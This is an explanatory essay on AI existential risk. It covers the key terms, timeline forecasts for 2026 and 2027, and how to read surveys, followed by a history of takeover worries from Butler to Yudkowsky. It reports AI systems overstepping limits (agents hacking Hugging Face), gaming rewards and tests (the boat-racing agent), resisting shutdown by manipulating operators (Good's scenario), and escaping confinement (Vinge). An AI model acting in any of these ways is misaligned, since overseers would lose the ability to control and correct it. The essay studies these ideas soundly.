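# Is machine intelligence an urgent problem? How the concern has been stated since 1863, and what the public and AI researchers think

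## What does it mean to call machine intelligence an urgent problem?

Machine intelligence is the ability of machines to do what takes intelligence in people, such as reasoning, planning or proving theorems. In debates about its risks, the phrase usually means machines at or above the human level, and the central concern is that such machines could escape human control. Writers have voiced this concern since 1863, and by 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies had too. Calling the problem urgent means that it is grave and also needs work now. Whether it needs work now depends on how large the danger is, how soon such machines could be built and how long preparing for them would take.

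### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. That definition is too loose for a forecast or a poll, so each group makes it more precise in its own way. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a machine to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores machines from 0 to 100 percent with the tests that psychologists use on people. The machine has to match the adult across the whole range, so one that is brilliant at most things but poor at storing long-term memories does not qualify. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 failed for this kind of reason. The comparison also finds that the 2025 definition leaves open whether a machine qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

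Other definitions of AGI are based on the labour market or on scientific discovery. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which a system would pass if it could arrive at general relativity knowing only the physics of 1911.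 Few jobs require that kind of discovery, so a machine that meets the LEAP definition might still fail the Einstein Test.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines two milestones on the way there. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Many people expect the second to follow soon after the first because they think machines able to design better machines would improve very fast, an idea known as the intelligence explosion.

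An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. It can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. For example, a program rewarded for passing tests that learns to alter them is misaligned in a small way. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A comfortable world in which machines made every important decision, and people could never take that power back, would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, but a disaster that killed a million people would not.

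### Four claims that people run together

The sentence "machine intelligence is an urgent problem" bundles at least four claims:

- Machines at or above the human level are possible.
- They would be dangerous.
- They are near.
- People can do useful work on the problem now.

Well-informed people can and do accept some of these claims while rejecting others. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, doubts the claim of possibility, or at least the usual argument for it. Speaking to Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence a science-fiction term and disputed the reasoning of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns of extinction. On Jordan's account, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain functions, that they can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that pooling what the copies learn would produce something like exponential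 growth. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and is building a new AI company, disputes the claim of danger. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that the agents did what their operators had asked, inside badly designed, leaky enclosures. Jordan also blames bad engineering, and says chemical engineers would never let explosions happen to see how bad they could get. Neither is alarmed about extinction. But if better engineering would have stopped the break-in, there is useful work to do, so both men seem to accept the fourth claim in a modest form.

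Other sceptics accept that superintelligence is possible but doubt the timetable. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sees no human ability that machines could not in principle replicate, and thinks the believers in imminent superintelligence are right about where AI is heading. But self-improvement may be slower than they expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual. Williams admits that no argument for these doubts is decisive, and concludes that sceptics must allow for being wrong and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk on AI and jobs, attributes the delay to society rather than to the machines. It argues that restructuring work around a new technology takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, which adopted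 coding agents early.

Someone who does not believe machine intelligence is near can still want work on the problem to begin. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil predicts much later dates than Kokotajlo, but they agreed that civilisation needs a workable plan, though not on what it should contain. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo and the other AI Futures forecasters call a pause, or at least a substantial slowing, incredibly urgent.

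### When must work begin?

Urgency depends on timing as well as danger, so two people can agree about the danger and disagree about whether anyone needs to act this decade. Suppose that preparing for a dangerous machine takes 15 years. If the machine arrives in 50 years, work can wait for 35. If it arrives in 20, work must begin within five. If it arrives in 10, work should have begun five years ago, and people who start today will be two thirds of the way through when it arrives.

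Nobody knows the date, and that uncertainty changes the calculation. If each of the three dates is equally likely, the average wait is just under 27 years, and subtracting 15 suggests starting in about 12. But by then the machine has already arrived in one of the three cases and is about eight years away in another. Planning by the average leaves enough time only if the true date is 50 years off. Early dates therefore matter a great deal to the decision, even for someone who thinks they are less likely than late ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies the same reasoning to both early and late dates, arguing that a plan is bad if it depends on superintelligence arriving after 2027, and also bad if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

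An unworried reader can accept all of this arithmetic but dispute the 15 years for preparation. If safety only requires building better enclosures, preparation might take two years. Or perhaps nobody can prepare usefully for machines whose design is still unknown, in which case early effort is mostly wasted however near they are. Early alarm may also do harm. Jordan thinks that talk of superintelligence, once it dominates public debate, harms young people and the development of the technology.

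### How far apart were the forecasts in late 2026?

Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had just estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he said he had changed his mind, citing METR's estimate among other findings.

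| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Mowshowitz |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI, as human-level cognition across a broad range | Within two to three years | Kanchwala |
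| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion giving AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Patel |

Erdil's median is the year by which Erdil gives full automation a 50 percent chance of having happened. The dates 2040 and 2027 refer to different events, so the 13-year gap between them is misleading. On the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029, Erdil gave odds of about 20 percent and Kokotajlo gave over 50 percent, a difference neither considered huge. People disagree far more about other milestones. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate the arrival of AI that could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks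 it may never come.

The AI Futures forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues took the estimate to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 percent. They then kept only the model runs that fit the new figure, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Such a large miss is good evidence that progress is faster than the group had assumed, but it is also a reason for caution about the model's next forecast. The forecasters published in a hurry and could not say firmly why the model had been wrong.

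Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a different objection, which is that METR measured the automation of AI research but not the step from there to machines that beat experts at everything else. People with longer timelines dispute that step, since it may depend on data from other fields that researchers can gather only slowly. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter. The objection weakens the 35–65 percent figure more than it weakens the forecast of an automated researcher. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also argued that no explosion is imminent, and Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, now doubts that the safety debate should depend on that question.

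Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of events. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. What the leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Erdil's forecast has also changed. In 2025, Erdil argued to Patel that automating literally all remote work would take about another 30 years. A distant date is therefore not automatically the cautious forecast, though success in predicting benchmarks and products is weaker evidence of how fast whole economies will change.

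### What to check in a survey about AI

Most of the evidence on what larger groups think comes from surveys, and the results depend on the sample, meaning the people who answered. LEAP's public sample, about 1,400 people at the start, consisted largely of especially engaged participants from earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the American population. Weighting can correct for a sample with too many graduates, for example, but cannot easily correct for one with too many people who like answering long questionnaires about the future.

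The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who answer it. A low rate does not prove that the results are biased, but it leaves room for non-response bias, the distortion that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from people who do not. For example, a survey might invite 1,000 researchers, exactly half of whom are worried. If 20 percent of the worried researchers and 10 percent of the others reply, 100 of the 150 replies come from worried researchers, and the survey puts the worried share at two thirds instead of half. If 15 percent of each group had replied, the response rate would have been the same and the result correct.

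Wording can shift a result just as much. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panellists would agree that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert answers were 80 percent and 2050. If 2050 is treated as the year by which such agreement is as likely as not, given that it happens before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40 percent. This figure is rough because the medians come from separate answers, but it is low enough to make "experts expect AGI by 2050" misleading. In an earlier LEAP question, the institute asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for AI progress. Someone certain of moderate progress might still expect a tenth of the panel to pick "rapid", so an answer of 10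 percent is not a 10 percent chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out the problem, and the institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Surveys also measure at least three different attitudes. Worry is how concerned people say they are. Estimated probability is the chance they give to an outcome, informally called p(doom) when the outcome is an existential catastrophe from AI. Salience is how high they rank the issue against others. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent may worry much more than someone who puts it at 30 percent, and both may name the cost of living when a pollster asks for the country's most important problem.

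Finally, the answers to a survey can be summarized by their median or their mean, and the two can differ widely. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent, and the mean, the sum of the answers divided by five, is 16.2 percent. If the most worried researcher moves from 55 to 95 percent, the mean rises to 24.2 percent and the median stays at 5. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, but the mean reflects how high the most worried minority's estimates are, which may matter to someone deciding how much to spend on precautions. A headline could accurately use either figure, but readers would get very different impressions of the researchers' views.

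## Who first warned that machines might take control, and who listened?

The worry that machines might take control appeared in print on 13 June 1863, when the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, ran a letter signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer, wrote it. He had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in the colony. Benjamin Disraeli had come close to the idea in an 1844 novel. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about self-reproducing machines, the novel's narrator remarked that the sight of machines making machines filled the mind with "awful" speculation. Disraeli did not develop the idea further, as Butler later did.

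### Machines as successors

In *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler wrote that machinery had developed far faster than any animal or plant, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He thought machines evolved by being useful to people, much as living things evolve by natural selection. People keep and improve the designs that serve them, so small watches might one day replace big clocks entirely. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to serve machines as intellect had served humans. He predicted that, in the course of ages, people would become "the inferior race".

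Butler expected machines to keep people alive, because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build their offspring. Machines would treat people about as well as farmers treat horses and dogs, and people might even live better than before. Machines would stop depending on people only if they could reproduce by themselves, which Butler thought very remote. He still ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and argued that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

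That last argument is the strongest in the letter, because a society can lose control of its machines by becoming unable to live without them, even if the machines have no minds or wishes. The comparison with evolution is weaker, since people choose which machines to build and could presumably choose otherwise. Butler addressed this objection in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose traveller finds a country that destroyed most of its machinery after a scholar published a warning. The scholar argues that people profit from better machines and so keep improving them, whatever the result for humanity. Machines, on this account, prey on "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". The scholar is not reassured by how little consciousness machines have now, because a mollusc doesn't have much either and machines are advancing far faster than animals.

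Reviewers took these chapters as a joke at Darwin's expense. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called their theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it for fun, then put it in the novel to show how easily an ingenious writer can defend nonsense. His real target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler again denied that he was laughing at Darwin and complained that no reviewer had spotted the book he was aiming at. In another letter, he assured Darwin that he had intended "no villainy by the machines". Readers who accept this account can treat the chapters as a lesson in how a seductive comparison misleads people. *Notes on the Argument-Structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the Machines'* takes roughly this approach.

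Butler may not have been telling Darwin the whole truth, since he revered him and had good reason to play the idea down. He had also written two more articles about machines in 1865, before the novel. One of them treated machines as extra limbs of the human body rather than as rivals, and in a later preface to *Erewhon* Butler wrote that this view had led him to a biological theory he believed "to be quite sound". The historian Lewis Mumford thought that only the call to destroy all machines was unserious, according to *darwin among the machines*, a web essay named after Butler's letter. Butler was probably playing with an idea that he couldn't quite dismiss. Even if he made the argument for fun, it could still be a good one.

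The letter reached newspaper readers in a young colony. Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) identifies the piece from the *Press* that Darwin admired and tried to have an editor reprint as an 1862 dialogue on the origin of species, not the letter. The novel did much better, and Butler reported that an unusually large first edition had sold in a very short time. Its readers enjoyed it as satire but did not act on its warning.

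In 1879 the novelist George Eliot imagined machines that repair and reproduce themselves, put first labourers and then intellectuals out of work, and finally run a planet on which nothing is conscious. Butler believed Eliot had "cribbed" from him. *Babbage Meets Darwin* gives good reasons to think that Eliot, who knew Darwin and had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, could have reached the idea on her own.

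### Was Turing joking?

Butler's most important later reader was Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of the computer. Turing's mother said he was fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens. In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said the species should feel "greatly humbled". He called the danger remote but "not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

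In another talk from about the same time, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should expect "the machines to take control" sooner or later, and noted that *Erewhon* had already described this.

Scholars disagree about how to take this. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, reads it as gentle mockery of people who feared the new "electronic brains". Her evidence is mostly Turing's tone. He compared the humiliation of losing to a machine with that of losing to a pig or a rat, suggested the off switch with a straight face, and cited a satire as his authority. She grants that the humour has "a serious edge", and thinks Turing seemed almost to welcome the lesson in humility.

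Bernardo Gonçalves, who has studied Turing's irony in its historical setting, argues that the jokes had a point and that Turing meant the forecast. Turing made the same case every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests he was serious. In a 1947 lecture he predicted that experts whose work machines could take over would protect themselves with "well chosen gibberish". In 1948 he observed that intellectuals are as unwilling as anyone else to admit a rival to human intellect, and that "they have more to lose". In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he described the abilities he had in mind as possibilities of the near future "rather than Utopian dreams". A friend from Cambridge recalled that Turing often mixed jokes with serious points. On this reading, he was laughing at such experts and intellectuals, and he hoped that machines would take away some of their power.

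The texts support Gonçalves's view that Turing believed the prediction. The pig and the rat are funny, but Turing's point was that people ignore that possibility because it lies millions of years off, whereas "this new danger is much closer". The appeal to *Erewhon* is also weaker evidence of mockery than it looks, because Proudfoot takes Butler to have been ridiculing opponents of the machine age, but Butler named a quite different target in his letter to Darwin. Proudfoot is more convincing about Turing's attitude to the fearful. In the 1950 paper, Turing answered people who found thinking machines too dreadful to contemplate by saying they needed consolation rather than refutation, and suggested they look for it in the transmigration of souls. Turing apparently expected machines to take control and was not especially alarmed, so it is a little misleading to list him among those who warned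 of it.

Turing reached a large audience through *The Times* and later the BBC. In 1949 *The Times* printed his view that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect in every field. A Benedictine monk wrote to the paper urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. The *British Medical Journal* thought Turing probably did not mean his remark about a machine writing sonnets "to be taken too seriously". The debate that followed was about whether machines could think, and hardly anyone asked what to do if they could.

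### Machines that do exactly what they are told

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the worry a more practical form. His article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in May 1960, disputed the belief that a machine can never surpass its maker. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to beat him at draughts. Wiener also warned that such machines work so fast that people may not understand what one is doing until it has finished.

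If people cannot step in partway, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He doubted that they would be, and pointed to old stories about wishes. In "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. His modern example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and leave the country in ruins, even without malice or consciousness.

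Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from those by rules the programmer set. Samuel accepted that a program might one day rewrite its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only after someone had told it how. He argued that anyone who thought a machine could develop a will of its own had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

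Samuel's argument still holds in part. A machine's behaviour can be explained without supposing that it rebelled, and the explanation leads back to people, who remain responsible for it. Yann LeCun made a similar point in 2026 when he said that the AI agents which broke into Hugging Face had done what their operators asked. But Wiener could have agreed with all of this, because his main fear was that machines would pursue our purposes too literally, as the monkey's paw does when it grants exactly what its owners ask for. Samuel had refuted a different claim, that machines might form purposes of their own.

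Samuel's slogan is less reassuring now than when he wrote it. He pictured a programmer who writes the rules, but engineers now train most AI systems on examples and rewards, and nobody writes out the rules that the finished system follows. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described a program that they had rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets while crashing into other boats and catching fire, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. In Samuel's sense, nothing came out that its designers had not put in, but the result was not what they wanted. Samuel also offered a false choice between magic and illusion, because a person can believe that the human will is real and that a physical brain produces it.

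Both men were writing for scientists who read *Science*. Wiener developed the theme in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), which won a National Book Award after his death, so the warning was heard. But few engineers worried about the problem, because the machines of 1960 were too weak.

### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, explained why machines might overtake people suddenly, which Butler and Wiener had not done. The blogger lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the argument to a 1959 paper in which Good wrote that a good enough machine could "be put to work designing an even better machine". He expected an explosion to follow, which might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he wrote, was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings".

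Good's better-known version, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
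5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The fourth step is the most doubtful. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the machine after 50 generations is about 117 times as good as the first. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before, the machines never get more than about 21 percent better than the first. Good's premises do not establish which case is closer to the truth. Even the first case is an explosion only if the generations come quickly, since 50 generations at one a decade would take 500 years.

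In the fifth step, Good relied on the machine to explain how to control it, but people could trust the explanation only if the machine were already docile. By 1970 he was giving this problem more thought. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good explained why people could not count on turning off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

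Good nevertheless supported building such machines. His 1965 paper opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". The paper appeared in a specialist annual, *Advances in Computers*, but Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which showed a mass audience a computer that kills crew members. In 1970 he called for an association to consider the implications of such machines, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

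### What did researchers do in the 1970s?

The nearest thing to Good's association was a meeting in June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, Italy. Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh and was a close friend of Good's from their codebreaking days, brought ten men together there with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. Nearly all the participants worked in computing. The exception was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". The villa's director thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

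Michie circulated Good's paper beforehand, and at the start and end of the meeting he handed out a questionnaire that included a question about whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". The group's list of dangers included losing control of systems too complex to understand, the transfer of decisions from people to machines, "aids for political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. They also discussed remedies, such as state control of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. But they signed a conclusion that committed them to nothing. In it they acknowledged increasingly important social consequences and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

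Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous in saying it was "too early", citing their confident speculation and the threat to their funding. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought it too early to speculate about social effects, but was sure that AI would help people to understand the consequences of different policies. The evidence about funding is more circumstantial. Michie first planned to discuss only threats, then added benefits while the mathematician James Lighthill was preparing a report for the government that criticised Michie's field. Powell says only that the report might have influenced him. A simpler possible explanation is that the participants could name the dangers but had no idea what to do about them with the machines of 1972.

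Michie put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists and published the results in 1973. About half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Researchers were already divided half a century before the surveys that made their disagreement well known. Few of them wanted to pursue the matter. Michie requested £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour had warned him that the group showed little support for the idea. He then tried to hold a second conference on a Greek island in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants.

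Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a different objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was shocked that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists seriously proposed automating therapy. He worried less about machines seizing power than about people handing it to them. He wrote that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". His objection hardly depends on forecasts of superintelligence. It applies even to a crude program once a court or hospital relies on it, and a more capable program would not necessarily remove the problem.

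McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and he thought the answer was nothing. Weizenbaum replied that the question was a moral one, because even a machine that reached the same verdicts would lack the human experience that gives anyone the standing to judge a person. The psychologist Richard Gregory, whose 1971 paper Michie had used to win funding for the Serbelloni meeting, had come close to this view, arguing that adding up outcomes could not settle whether a machine should be a judge. But human judges can be biased or careless, and a defendant might reasonably prefer a fair machine to an unfair person.

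Unlike the Serbelloni group, Weizenbaum wrote for general readers and criticized his colleagues directly. McCarthy responded by calling the book "moralistic and incoherent". Michie had included a paper by Weizenbaum in the reading for Serbelloni, but Powell reports that Michie, in his review of the book, accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy" and defended science as, on balance, a force for good.

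## How did the warning become a serious argument between 1980 and 2022?

By 1980 people had barely begun the discussion of safeguards that I. J. Good had hoped for. In 1982 Good observed that philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years, and suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence but that we have little choice about building them, because only a fast-growing, highly competent culture could survive the plagues and asteroids that will come sooner or later. Neither man explained how to get the help of such machines without the danger. lukeprog lists both remarks among the early ideas about AI risk.

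### Vinge's deadline

In March 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put a date on the idea at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity because he thought nobody could predict what would follow. He considered human extinction possible, but not necessarily the scariest outcome.

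Vinge also explained why he thought the obvious precautions would fail. People might lock the machine up and let it only answer questions. But if it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it could do a year of thinking in about half a minute of their time, and sooner or later it would find some "helpful advice" that would also set it free. People might instead build strict rules into the machine, but rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, so competitors would build machines without them. Laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

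The argument about competition is the more important of the two, since it applies even if confinement works. But it holds only if rivals can never agree to hold back, and Vinge did little to defend that assumption. He was more careful about the date. He wrote that the Singularity might never come if single neurons compute far more than most people believed. In that case, he thought, progress in hardware might level off in the early 2000s, but computing power kept growing.

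### Joy and his critics

Seven years later the concern reached a much larger audience through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long article in *Wired*. Bill Joy was harder to dismiss than a novelist because he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a leading computer company. He wrote that a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar had persuaded him that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by about 2030 as they were in 2000, which he thought might be enough to build such a robot.

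Joy grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) because all three could produce things that copy themselves, which bombs can't do. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research that is too dangerous, and cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries as a model. That example is less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

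Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, noted that July that the article had attracted a lot of attention. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of tunnel vision. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a small nuclear plant in every home and pessimists had foreseen apocalypse. Both groups overlooked the protesters, regulators and treaties that slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Brown and Duguid also thought that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They argued that worries about robots were premature because computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or linguistic competence of a five-year-old.

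That was a fair description of the robots of 2000, but it has aged badly on language. Their point about society has lasted better. They argued that Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters they predicted by warning people about them, and they were grateful to Joy for doing the same. This is no reason to relax, because a warning prevents a disaster only if people act on it.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he objected to Joy's remedy of abandoning whole fields, which he argued would deprive the sick of treatments and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and cited computer viruses as a self-copying danger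 that defences had largely contained.

Neither Joy nor his critics said much about what an intelligent robot would try to do. Joy borrowed an economic argument from Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, but that argument is not about the robots' own aims.

### Yudkowsky changes sides

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to develop that missing part, began as an enthusiast. At 17, in a mailing-list post announcing two new web pages, he offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the work.

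Yudkowsky later criticized his early reasoning in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He had argued in 1997 that if life has no meaning, then no choice matters, so that possibility can be ignored. If life does have a meaning, people are probably not clever enough to find it, so they should build something that is. This is close to Good's suggestion of 1982. Yudkowsky came to realize he had assumed, without noticing, that any mind clever enough to work out what is right would feel bound to do it. A machine might fully understand what people mean by "right" and have no motive to act on it.

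The Institute's purpose changed accordingly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to describe a design for a reliably benevolent mind. His best-known early statement, a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume called *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), warns that people tend to think they understand AI long before they do. In one example, a machine is trained on pictures of smiling faces to make people happy. It might do well while it is weak, then fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles once it has the power. Its designers would have seen nothing wrong during training, because real smiles and happiness had always occurred together. Norbert Wiener had feared that people would state the wrong purpose, and Yudkowsky added that they might not find out which purpose a machine had learned until it was too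 powerful to correct.

The argument no longer depended on when such machines would arrive. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the Institute's name since 2013), gives no forecast. But anyone who wanted to solve safety first still had to worry that others would build the machines sooner. In September 2008 Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, raised this under one of Yudkowsky's posts, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Legg wrote that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on doing so would lose the race and have no influence on the outcome. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness could not be added afterwards, and that the people urging speed had not understood even the basic problems.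 Both could be right, in which case the first powerful AI would probably be unsafe. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to help, and told Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he could not see any reasonable law delaying AI for very long, though MIRI later called for an international halt.

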